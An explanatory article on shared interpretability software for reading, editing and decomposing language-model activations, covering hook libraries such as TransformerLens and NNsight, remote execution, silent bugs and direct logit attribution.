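# Shared software for decomposing neural network activations

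## Activations, the residual stream and what the software does

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output, using the numbers inside the network as evidence. A language model computes many of these numbers for every word of text, and none is labeled with what it represents. Researchers use a handful of shared, mostly open-source libraries to read the numbers out of a running model, split them into parts that a person might understand, and score the result. These libraries all work with *activations*. An activation is the vector (a list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per number) that a network computes at one point in its forward pass for one token. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output, and a token is a word or a fragment of one.

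Two libraries can return different activations for the same model and sentence, and both can be correct. Understanding why requires some knowledge of what a language model computes.

### From tokens to next-token scores

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer begins with a table, the embedding, that holds one vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that is a standard research subject in the field. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a range from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors for the input tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 Small and 96 in GPT-3, and each layer has an attention part and an MLP part.

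Attention moves information from one token's position to another's. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that token. It then compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to one. The head averages the values using those weights, then multiplies the average by a fourth matrix to produce its output. One well-studied kind, the induction head, gives most weight to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "Michael Jordan" has already appeared in an article, an induction head helps the model predict "Jordan" the next time "Michael" appears.

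The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token's vector at a time:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function that acts on each number separately, for instance by replacing negative numbers with zero. The outputs of $\sigma$ are the neurons. A typical MLP has four neurons for every dimension of $x$.

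Before each attention part and each MLP, a normalisation step brings the incoming vector to a standard scale. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by a final matrix, the unembedding, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for the widely used library TransformerLens, gives GPT-2 Small a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store, ending at "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The logit for "John" is 4.276 higher than the logit for "Mary", which makes "John" about 72 times as probable. If John is the giver instead, the logit for "Mary" is 2.738 higher, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable.

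### The residual stream as a sum

In a transformer a layer's output does not replace its input. The model adds the output to the vector that was already there. Elhage and colleagues named the running total at each token position the *residual stream*, and it has a simple form. Write $x_0$ for the embedding (in GPT-2 this includes a second vector for the token's position), $a_k$ for the attention output of layer $k$ and $m_k$ for its MLP output. After layer $\ell$ the stream is

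$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

The attention term splits further, because an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its final stream is, apart from a few constants, the sum of 157 vectors: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

Normalisation does not appear in the formula. In the usual design it acts on the copy of the stream that a layer takes in, not on the stream itself, so the sum still holds exactly. But normalisation makes it harder to isolate one term's effect on later layers, because the normalising factor depends on all the terms together. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the standard way to handle this. For a fixed input, normalisation amounts to an approximately linear map and one scaling number. Researchers can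 fold most of the map into the neighbouring matrices and treat the scaling number as a common reweighting of every term. This folding is an example of *weight processing*, which rewrites a model's weights so that its predictions stay the same while its activations become easier to analyse.

The residual stream is a sum, but each term depends on the earlier ones, so removing an early head's output also changes many later outputs. A layer can also cancel what an earlier one added. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in some MLP neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights.

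The same paper points out that many more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. In a 50-layer model whose MLPs each have four neurons per stream dimension, the 25 MLPs before the midpoint have a total of 100 neurons per dimension, and the 25 after it have another 100.

### Why single neurons mislead, and the superposition hypothesis

Researchers can sometimes interpret a network by studying one neuron at a time. Barez and colleagues describe early studies of recurrent networks, an older design for text, in which researchers found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Very often, though, a neuron responds strongly to several things that appear unrelated. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and we cannot tell from its activation alone which of those things is present.

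Individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less likely to be meaningful than individual MLP neurons. An MLP applies the function $\sigma$ to each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect individual neurons to mean something, but nothing comparable happens to the stream. If we rotated the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no particular reason for any single coordinate to mean anything.

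The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is the *superposition hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a layer represents many more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model is thought to represent, such as "this text is in French". *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to studies of word embeddings from around 2016 to 2018.

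In a simple case, three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, measuring the vector along that feature's direction gives 1, and measuring it along either of the others gives −0.5. Discarding the negative readings leaves only the feature that is present. If all three features are present at strength 1, their directions cancel and the vector is zero, so none of them can be recovered. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are present at a time. It also makes neurons polysemantic, because at least one of the two axes picks up more than one feature however they are oriented. High-dimensional spaces can hold far more features because they have room for enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives a mathematical treatment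 in which the number of features a model can store and read back may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, provided that few are active on any one input.

This shows that superposition is possible and would be useful, but whether it describes real language models is less settled. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies the idea to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, claims only that superposition happens "in at least some situations", and bases this on toy networks that Elhage and others built in 2022. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons are weak evidence, because Lecomte and others found in 2024 that they can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Finding interpretable directions is also weak evidence, since the methods can find them where there is no superposition. A survey from September 2026, *Feature Superposition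 in Neural Networks* (2026), still lists whether superposition is a true description of trained models or merely a useful one as an open question. According to the survey, the answer depends on which features one lists beforehand, how much error one tolerates, and what sort of decoder one allows, and none of the trained networks it covers has a measurement that fixes all three.

### Latents and features

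If the hypothesis is roughly right, it makes sense to look for the directions. Most of the software does this by learning a *dictionary*, a set of directions whose sparse weighted sums approximate a model's activations. It usually learns the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that encodes an activation into a few active units and rebuilds the activation from them. Each unit of a dictionary is called a *latent*. A latent has one direction, and it has an activation value for each token.

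Many papers call latents features, which makes it hard to ask whether a given latent matches a feature of the text. In the framework of *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, the value of a feature depends only on the input text, so features exist whether or not anybody has trained a model. A latent exists because someone ran a training script, and the number of latents is a setting in that script. Changing that setting doesn't change the features of the text, such as whether it is in French.

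A latent that is active on most French text may also be active on Catalan, be inactive on French recipes, or be responding to accented letters. Even if it tracks French perfectly, the model may not use its direction. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly than the definition above, as a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects the behaviour tied to it. They also warn that many of the units sparse autoencoders produce may be "non-causal or illusory". Under either definition, researchers need to test whether a latent corresponds to a feature.

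### What the shared software is for

Libraries in this area do three jobs, which are worth distinguishing because a mistake in one can look like a finding in another.

The software's first function is to give users access to activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) observes that ordinary machine-learning software is designed for training and running models. Such software gives little help to someone who wants to examine the inside of a trained model. An access library such as TransformerLens names places in the model, called *hook points*, where the user's code can copy or replace an activation. Deliberately replacing an activation to see what it affects is called an *intervention*.

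Next, the software decomposes the activations. It either learns a dictionary from them or loads one that somebody else has trained. SAELens, a library for sparse autoencoders, is a common choice for this step.

The software also helps researchers measure how good the parts are and publish them where others can inspect them. SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, is one tool for measuring their quality.

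Each job uses the previous job's output without checking it. A dictionary trained on activations from one access library may receive slightly different vectors from another, so a poor benchmark score could result mostly from how the model was loaded rather than from the dictionary.

### From hand-written hooks to libraries

Before these libraries existed, researchers working on small models mostly wrote their own code in notebooks, using hooks in the machine-learning framework PyTorch to run a function whenever a chosen part of a network ran. This no longer worked once a model was too large for one machine, so the AI company Anthropic built an internal tool with named "probe points" for reading and changing activations. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool, which took about 1,000 lines of code on top of the company's existing infrastructure. Neel Nanda later left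 Anthropic, found the open-source tools badly lacking, and wrote his own library modelled on Garcon's interface. He first released it as EasyTransformer, a name that TransformerLens' *Getting Started* page still mentions for people with old code. The preferred citation under its present name, TransformerLens, dates from 2022. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presented NNsight, which also lets researchers run experiments on large models hosted elsewhere. *TransformerLens 2.0* (Meyer) announced the removal of the sparse-autoencoder code from TransformerLens and directed users to Joseph Bloom's separate library, SAELens. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) added a public library for attribution graphs, which chart how latents influence one another on a single prompt and can be displayed on the website Neuronpedia. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson,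 2026) described a rebuilt version that wraps a model's original code instead of reimplementing it as earlier versions had.

### Reproduction, replication and comparability

People share this software partly in the hope of making results easier to check. Checking can mean several things. *Reproduction* means getting the same result from the same code and data. *Replication* means getting the same finding from a new run or a new implementation. *Comparability* means that two reported numbers measure the same quantity.

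One result in the TransformerLens demonstration notebook passes the first test but, barring a coincidence, fails the second. The notebook shows how to *ablate* an attention head, which means removing its output (here by setting part of the head's computation to zero) to see how much worse the model predicts. The loss, a measure of prediction error, rises from 3.999 to 4.117. The ablated head is number 7 of the first layer in the text, but number 8 in the code. Running the notebook should give 4.117 again, so the result reproduces, but someone who writes new code from the text will remove a different head and has no reason to expect the same number.

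A slip like this is easy to fix once noticed, but randomness in training is harder to deal with. A setting called the seed determines the random numbers a dictionary starts from, and a latent that appears every time with one seed may have no counterpart with another. Barez and colleagues count this instability among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders. For very large models, outside groups can be unable to reproduce results at all. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that such a group may have to duplicate the whole computing environment before it can rerun anything.

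Researchers can get results that aren't comparable even when all their code is correct. Up to version 2, TransformerLens processed a model's weights by default when loading it. The new loader in version 3.0 leaves the weights as published unless the user asks for the old processing, as Larson explains. Suppose two researchers measure the average length of GPT-2 Small's residual-stream vectors after layer 6, one with each default. The model's predictions will be the same and each measurement will be repeatable, but the two lengths will differ because the old default removes part of every vector that the layers add to the stream.

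## Getting at a model's activations: hooks, wrappers and remote execution

Libraries differ in how they provide hook points (named places where a user's code can read or replace an activation), and they are easiest to compare by following one small experiment through each. The experiment runs GPT-2 Small on a sentence, reads the output of layer 5, adds a fixed vector $d$ to it at every token, and runs the remaining layers on the result. Researchers call this steering, because a well-chosen $d$ can push the model's text towards a topic or style. The libraries count layers from zero, so layer 5 is the sixth of the model's 12, and its output is the residual stream at that depth.

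A researcher can add a vector $d$ to the output of layer 5 without a special library. A PyTorch model is a nested set of modules, each of which takes an input and returns an output, and a user can attach a function, called a hook, to any of them. The researcher writes a hook that adds $d$ to the output it receives, attaches it to layer 5, runs the model and then removes the hook. PyTorch calls the hook when layer 5 finishes and passes the modified output to layer 6.

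Hook code often has to change when the researcher switches models, because layers are stored under different names, such as `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama. The format of a module's output also varies. A hook can access only a module's inputs and outputs, so it misses values computed in between, such as attention weights. If the researcher forgets to remove a hook that edits activations, the edit also applies to every later run.

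### Reimplementing the model or wrapping it

TransformerLens has dealt with these problems in two ways. Up to version 2, it ran its own implementation of every model, in a class named `HookedTransformer`. This class was one general transformer, so loading GPT-2 meant converting the published weights to fit it. At each place of interest, the code passes the activation through a small module that returns its input unchanged unless the user has attached a function there. The modules have the same names in every model the class supports. For example, the output of layer 5 is at `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` and its attention weights are at `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern`. For the steering experiment, the researcher passes a module name and a function to `run_with_hooks`, which attaches the function, runs the model and then removes the function. The Rust library candle-mi accepts the same names.

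This design made it hard to add models. Larson, who became the main maintainer in February 2026, calls this the biggest pain point of the first two versions. Each new architecture took substantial effort to reimplement, and any difference from the original code could cause bugs. That code is in Transformers, the Hugging Face library that most researchers use to load open models.

Version 3.0 runs the Hugging Face code itself. The new class, `TransformerBridge`, uses an *architecture adapter* to match the parts of a particular Hugging Face model to a short list of standard components and put hook points around them. The steering experiment barely changes for the user. The hook point is now `blocks.5.hook_out`, but the old name still works as an alias, and `run_with_hooks` works as before. Larson counts 48 supported architectures, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version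 2.0 was released.

TransformerLens' migration guide lists loading options that the new bridge class dropped, including one for spreading a model over several GPUs and one for loading only the first few layers. To get the old default weight processing, users have to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading the model. Larson plans to keep `HookedTransformer` throughout version 3 and remove it in the next major version.

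### Describing the experiment before running it

NNsight also uses the original model code, but it has the researcher describe the whole experiment first and then runs the description together with the model. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, the description is an *intervention graph*. They begin with the model's own computation graph, $C = (V, A, E)$, where $V$ is a set of values, $A$ is a set of operations and $E$ is the set of edges between them. An edit is a second, smaller graph $C' = (V', A', E')$ with two sets of edges that connect it to the first:

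$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A' \qquad\qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The edges in $\mathcal{G}$, called *getters*, carry values from the model into the researcher's operations, and the edges in $\mathcal{S}$, called *setters*, carry results back. In the steering experiment, the only operation in $C'$ adds $d$. A getter passes the output of layer 5 to this operation, and a setter passes the sum to layer 6 in place of the original output.

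The combined graph must not contain a cycle. If a getter reads the value $v_i$ and a setter writes to the operation $a_l$, the model must have no path from $a_l$ to $v_i$, and a matching condition applies to paths inside $C'$. An edit can therefore add layer 5's output to layer 10's, but not the reverse, because layer 10's output depends on layer 5's. To do the reverse, a researcher has to run the model twice, saving layer 10's output on the first pass and adding it to layer 5's on the second.

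In practice the researcher opens a block of code with `model.trace(...)` and writes ordinary Python inside it. The steering takes one line:

```
model.transformer.h[5].output = model.transformer.h[5].output + d
```

In the published design, this line only adds nodes to the graph when Python reaches it, and the graph runs once the block ends. The user marks any value they want to keep with `.save()`. In an example with Llama 3.1 8B, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in layer 16 to the value 10 at the last token of "The truth is the". The model then produces "lie" rather than "truth". The intervention takes six lines with standard PyTorch hooks and three with NNsight.

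A delay between writing a line and running it can make mistakes hard to trace. The developers of vLLM-Lens, a newer tool for large models, tried intervention graphs and found them difficult to debug. NNsight has since replaced them. According to its developer guide, the library now leaves the block before any of its code runs, extracts the code, and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. The documentation for NNsight 0.8.4 (November 2026) explains that code asking for a layer's output gets the actual values once the model reaches that layer. Instead of avoiding cycles, the code now has to ask for values in the order in which the model computes them, so a request to edit layer 5 is too late if it follows a request for layer 10.

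NNsight works with any PyTorch network, but it keeps each network's own module names. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) addresses this with a thin layer on top of NNsight that renames every model's modules to one scheme, close to Llama's. The steering line becomes `model.layers_output[5] = model.layers_output[5] + d` for GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. nnterp has gaps where it can't rely on Hugging Face's code to stay the same. To expose attention weights, it has to switch the model to a slower implementation of attention and find an intermediate variable by name, so a new Hugging Face release that renames the variable can break it. The wish list for version 1.3.0 still includes access to keys, queries and values.

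pyvene, a library from 2024 by Wu and others, asks for even less code. The researcher writes a configuration that states which module to intervene on and what kind of intervention to make, and pyvene attaches the hooks that collect and overwrite the activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues place it at a higher level of abstraction than NNsight and note that it can run on top of NNsight. This suits someone who wants to repeat a standard intervention across many layers. An unusual edit is easier to express directly as code.

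| Tool | Model code that runs | Layer 5's output in GPT-2 | Form of the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch hooks | Hugging Face's | output of `transformer.h[5]` | a function the user attaches and detaches |
| HookedTransformer | TransformerLens' own | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | a function paired with a name |
| TransformerBridge | Hugging Face's, behind an adapter | `blocks.5.hook_out` | a function paired with a name |
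| NNsight | Hugging Face's | `transformer.h[5].output` | an assignment inside a tracing block |
| nnterp | Hugging Face's, through NNsight | `layers_output[5]` | an assignment inside a tracing block |
| pyvene | Hugging Face's | an entry in a configuration | a choice of intervention type |

### Many experiments on one hosted model

To use any of these tools, a researcher needs somewhere to load the model. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, which takes many GPUs on several machines, and few academic groups have that many. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open models loaded and lets researchers run experiments on them remotely.

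To run an NNsight experiment remotely, a researcher adds `remote=True` to it. In the published design, NNsight then converts the intervention graph to JSON and sends it to NDIF, which routes it to the machines that hold the requested model. A model like Llama 3.1 405B is spread over many GPUs, and each receives the full graph but handles only its own slice of the parameters. NDIF stores the results, and the researcher's computer collects the values marked with `.save()`. The layer-by-layer activations stay on the cluster unless someone requests them.

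All users can share one loaded copy of the model because each edit exists only in the combined graph for one request and disappears when the request ends. Users also work with a copy of the parameters, so they can't change the originals. Anthropic's internal tool Garcon let researchers run arbitrary code on a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this made sharing unsafe, so each researcher needed a separate copy. Their argument that sharing is safe depends on requests being graphs of known operations. Current versions of NNsight extract and run the user's Python code, so that argument is no longer enough without an account of what NDIF allows the code to do.

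Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested when remote execution is faster than local execution, using OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They used *activation patching*, which replaces an activation with its value on a different input. On their own machine, the time to load a model grew almost in proportion to its size. NDIF already had the models loaded, and communication added a roughly constant delay, so the remote runs were faster for models of 3 billion parameters and up.

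In a test against Petals, a service that splits a model's layers among volunteers' computers, NDIF was about as fast at plain inference. It was much faster at patching, because Petals had to send the activations to the user's machine for editing and back, over a connection of about 60 megabytes per second.

NDIF can't help with models whose parameters are secret, such as GPT-4 or Claude. The developers invite companies to run the same kind of service on their own models.

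### Getting activations out of a fast inference engine

The Transformers library is too slow for serving language models to the public, so companies use inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, which are free to download. Interpretability researchers increasingly need the same speed. In *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, Goodfire gives the example of wanting a trillion-parameter model's activations on 3 billion tokens, which would take 347 days to collect at 100 tokens per second. Goodfire modified SGLang to get the throughput it needed.

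The engines get much of their speed from shortcuts that interfere with hooks. One of these, CUDA Graphs, records a sequence of GPU operations once and replays it without returning to Python, so Python hooks don't run during the replay. DMI, an open-source capture tool, provides a hook point that still works with CUDA Graphs. It copies activations into a dedicated area of GPU memory, and another process collects them from there.

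An engine batches tokens from many requests into each forward pass, and the mixture changes from one pass to the next as requests start and finish. The activation at layer 5 is then a stack of vectors from unrelated texts, and the array doesn't indicate which request each vector came from.

vLLM-Lens is a plugin for vLLM, available from the UK government's GitHub account, that solves this with the engine's own records. For each pass, vLLM stores a list of the positions where each request's tokens begin and a list of the corresponding request identifiers. Suppose request A has five tokens in the pass, B has one and C has three. The boundaries are then 0, 5, 6 and 9, so C's vectors are in rows 6 to 8. If only C asked for steering, the plugin adds $d$ to those three rows and leaves the rest alone. If B asked for its activations, the plugin copies row 5 to ordinary memory, compresses it without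 loss, and keeps it until B's text is complete. An off-by-one error here would give B a vector from somebody else's text, with exactly the right shape.

When several GPUs share the work of each layer, the vLLM-Lens plugin has to steer on all of them, since each needs the changed value to continue. It reads activations from only one, because all of them hold the same residual stream. The plugin covers only the residual stream, and its developers recommend NNsight or TransformerLens for work that needs more. PyPI's *recent updates for vllm-lens* (2026) dates version 1.0.0 to 13 March 2026 and version 1.1.0 to 14 April.

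IBM has a plugin with a wider range of uses. In *vLLM Hook v0* (2026), Ko and Chen distinguish passive use, where the plugin saves internal states for later analysis, from active use, where it changes them. In their example of passive use, the plugin checks attention weights for signs of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. vLLM has its own method for extracting hidden states, but according to IBM's *vLLM.hook* documentation, this requires loading a second, smaller model intended for a different purpose, which takes up GPU memory.

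Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of language models, released interp-engine on 31 August 2026. The engine runs all of the site's production work and uses vLLM by default (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*). It defines 34 hook points and gives them the same names in every architecture from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, so a researcher can compare two models at the same named point without writing special code for either. A few recent architectures carry several residual streams side by side, so "the residual stream after layer 5" no longer identifies a single vector. The 34 points include places in these architectures too. A visual guide shows where each point sits in a given model and how the software derives it. This helps because the same term can refer to slightly different places in two designs, for example before or after a normalisation step.

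### Speed comparisons

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who developed NNsight, compared it with three other libraries by running activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences, using a machine with four H100 GPUs. With Llama 3.1 8B, all four libraries took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds. They conclude that people with their own hardware should choose by features and convenience. As an exception, they note that TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model (20.6 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 6.0 for NNsight), probably because it was converting the weights. Their results also show that TransformerLens was slower at the patching itself on GPT-2 XL, taking 0.205 seconds compared with about 0.073 for the others.

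The test of vLLM-Lens was much larger. Its developers used the 30-billion-parameter OPT model to generate 1,000 completions for prompts from Alpaca, an instruction dataset, and extracted the residual stream at one layer for every token. They kept each library's default settings. For tools without automatic batching, they started with batches of 512 and halved the size until a batch fitted in memory.

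| Compared with | Speed of vLLM-Lens |
| --- | --- |
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 times as fast |
| NNsight 0.6.3, running on vLLM | 10.6 times as fast |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 times as fast |
| vLLM with no extraction | about 20% slower |

The NNsight result is odd because NNsight was slower on a fast engine than plain Transformers. The vLLM-Lens developers attribute most of this to problems that a later version of NNsight fixes. In a provisional test of that version, the two tools were equally fast on one GPU, and NNsight was 1.9 times slower on four. The 10.6 figure therefore applies to a particular release and is little evidence about the two designs. The developers also warn that they had tuned vLLM-Lens on the cluster used for the test, which may have favoured it, and that they didn't measure NNsight's remote execution. They think the test may understate vLLM-Lens's advantage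 in realistic use, where different requests in a batch need different treatment.

By these figures, TransformerLens was about 5.5 times slower than plain Transformers, whereas in the NNsight team's test it was about as fast as the other libraries on the larger models. The NNsight test timed a single pass over a small fixed batch, while the vLLM-Lens test timed the generation of long texts, where a library's handling of memory and earlier tokens affects speed much more. The vLLM-Lens test probably also used `HookedTransformer`, since the plugin was first released a month before `TransformerBridge`.

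vLLM-Lens has a stronger claim at sizes where the alternatives don't run at all. Its developers applied three lie-detection probes (simple classifiers that take activations as input) to 371 examples. Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, took 4 minutes and 26 seconds on 16 GPUs. They couldn't get a comparison from NNsight on vLLM, which ran out of memory when they used several machines.

The only figures available for interp-engine are its maker's own. Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a demonstration with the same model in which interp-engine finished about 7 times sooner. Throughput counts the tokens produced across many simultaneous requests, so a gain in throughput can be far larger than the speed-up one user sees. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reports that steering the small model Phi-3-mini took 25.1 seconds with Transformers and 2.71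 seconds with the plugin, while vLLM with no steering took 2.67 seconds. In that case nearly all of the gain comes from the engine, and the hooks add almost no time.

Each of these comparisons comes from developers of one of the tools compared. Independent tests seem to be lacking, and the tools change so quickly that a ratio from spring 2026 may no longer hold.

### Wrong activations without an error message

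A tool that returns the wrong activation without crashing is worse than a slow one, because the problem is harder to notice. Dumas writes that version 4.54 of the Transformers library caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments by changing what the layers of Llama and Qwen models return. Before that version, the layers returned a tuple, a Python container whose first item was the activation. From 4.54, they returned the activation itself, as a tensor (a PyTorch array of numbers).

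The bugs raised no errors because the old code remained valid. Suppose a researcher runs four prompts of ten tokens each through Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. With the tuple, `output[0]` is the whole activation, an array of size 4 × 10 × 4,096, but with the tensor it is only the activation for the first prompt, an array of size 10 × 4,096. Code that then selects the last token with `[:, -1]` used to get four vectors of 4,096 numbers. Now it gets ten single numbers, the last coordinate of the stream at each token of the first prompt.

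The error is harder to notice in steering. Code that adds $d$ to `output[0]` in place now steers the first prompt but not the other three, so the average effect over the batch is roughly a quarter of what it should be. A researcher could easily mistake the weaker effect for a property of the model. Testing the code on a single prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, because the old and new versions would then steer the same activations.

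The second case is a labeling error in HeadVis, Anthropic's tool for exploring attention heads, which Neuronpedia put online for 37 models in June 2026. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) demonstrated it on Qwen 3.5 0.8B, described there as having 24 layers with 8 heads each, 192 in total. A month later, *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a correction to HeadVis, which had been misnumbering the layers of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6. These models use full attention only in every fourth layer. At that ratio, the 0.8B model would have 6 full-attention layers with 48 heads in total.

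The site's pictures of what a head attends to could be accurate even if the layer number was wrong. The June post shows an induction head that responds to repetitions of a beetle's name, and there is no reason to doubt that the model has such a head. But anyone who took a layer number from the site that month and used it to ablate the head in their own code may have removed a different head. They might then have concluded that the head they meant to remove had no effect.

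### What validation suites check

Several tools now include self-tests. For example, when a user loads a model, nnterp checks that each module's output has the expected shape, that attention weights sum to one, that interventions change the model's output, and that skipping a layer doesn't let information flow backwards from later tokens. Dumas reports that these checks caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day. The shape check can detect that change because it left a dimension missing.

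The four checks are less likely to catch a mislabelled layer. In GPT-2, the attention output, the MLP output and the full layer output have the same shape in all 12 layers, and changing any of them will normally affect the prediction. A library that returned layer 6 under the name of layer 5 could therefore pass all four. Dumas calls them sanity checks and says that subtle bugs may get past them.

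The tests for TransformerBridge compare each adapter's output with that of the underlying Hugging Face model, and Larson uses the results to fill in a public table of which models work. This would have been a demanding test of `HookedTransformer`, which had to reproduce each model's arithmetic in its own code. The bridge runs the original code, so its output should match unless the wrapping disturbs something. The comparison doesn't detect misplaced hook points, because they don't affect the output until someone uses them. For example, if an adapter attached the name for the MLP output to the attention output, the model's predictions would still match Hugging Face's.

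interp-engine's checks compare it with other interpretability tools as well as with Transformers, on more than 50 models. Lin says that this turned up several incorrect outputs in the other tools, which he helped to fix, and the test scripts are in the public repository for anyone to rerun. Comparing tools can reveal a misplaced hook point that a comparison of final predictions would miss, provided that the tests look at the activations and that the tools don't share the mistake. They might well share it. Two libraries that take a layer's number from the same Hugging Face configuration will agree with each other whether or not the number means what their users think.

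The structure of the residual stream allows another check that doesn't need a second tool. In GPT-2, the stream after layer 5 minus the stream before it should equal the layer's attention output plus its MLP output, up to rounding. If a library has attached one of those names to the wrong place in the model, the two sides will almost certainly differ. But the equation holds in every layer, so it can't reveal a consistent error in the layer numbering. To find such an error, someone has to look up how the model is built.

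## Splitting the residual stream into the contributions of each component

The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so a researcher can work out how far each output pushed the model towards one next token rather than another, usually with *direct logit attribution*. This method normally explains the difference between two logits, such as "John" minus "Mary" in the earlier example. As *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out, this difference equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities. The softmax divides every token's exponentiated logit by the same total, which cancels when we compare two tokens.

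The derivation is simplest for root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm), which the Llama models use. Write the final stream as $x = \sum_i c_i$, where each $c_i$ is the output of one component (the embedding, an attention head or an MLP). RMSNorm divides $x$ by its scale

$$\rho(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}$$

and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma_j$. The logit of token $t$ is the dot product of the result with that token's unembedding vector $u_t$. For two tokens $y$ and $y'$ this gives

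$$\mathrm{logit}(y) - \mathrm{logit}(y') = \sum_i \frac{w \cdot c_i}{\rho(x)}, \qquad w = \gamma \odot (u_y - u_{y'})$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Each term of the sum is one component's attribution. The equation is exact, and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) states it as a proposition. But the attribution treats $\rho(x)$ as fixed, although the component itself helped to set it. Researchers call this freezing the normalisation scale.

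Not every paper includes the scale. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses the gain and the frozen scale, while *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) writes the decomposition without normalisation. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that leaving out the scale doesn't change how components rank at a single token. It does affect averages over many tokens, because tokens whose residual stream has a larger norm then count for more. Leaving out the gain can change the ranking even at a single token, because $\gamma$ multiplies coordinates by different amounts.

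### Attribution in TransformerLens

TransformerLens records the activations from a run in a cache, which has its own functions for splitting the stream. The John-and-Mary attribution takes three lines:

```
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
parts, labels = cache.decompose_resid(return_labels=True)
scores = cache.logit_attrs(parts, " John", incorrect_tokens=" Mary")
```

The second line splits the stream by layer. For GPT-2 Small it returns 26 vectors at each token position: the token and position embeddings, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs. The third line gives each vector a score by dividing it by the scale recorded at the final normalisation and projecting it onto the difference between the two unembedding vectors. The scores at the last position explain the prediction.

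For a finer split, TransformerLens' *transformer lens.ActivationCache* page recommends `get_full_resid_decomposition()`, which returns the contribution of each head and neuron. A neuron's contribution to the stream is its activation multiplied by its vector of output weights. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, and their contributions, together with the embeddings and some constants, add up to the same stream. `accumulated_resid()` returns the running total after each layer, which is what the logit lens uses.

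### A worked example

For example, a model's stream might have only two dimensions, with gains of 1 and an unembedding difference of (1, 1). The embedding is (2, 1), the attention output is (−3, 4) and the MLP output is (2, 2). They sum to (1, 7), whose scale is $\sqrt{(1 + 49)/2} = 5$. Their dot products with (1, 1) are 3, 1 and 4. Dividing these by 5 gives attributions of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, which sum to the logit difference of 1.6.

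If we now remove the attention output and leave the other two vectors as they are, the stream becomes (4, 3). Its scale is about 3.54, so normalising again gives a logit difference of 7 / 3.54, or about 1.98. The difference has risen by 0.38, although attention's contribution was positive. The attention vector pushed slightly towards $y$, but it also made the stream longer, which reduced what the other components contributed after normalisation. If we instead keep the scale at 5, removing attention lowers the logit difference by 0.2 to 7 / 5 = 1.4, as the attribution predicts.

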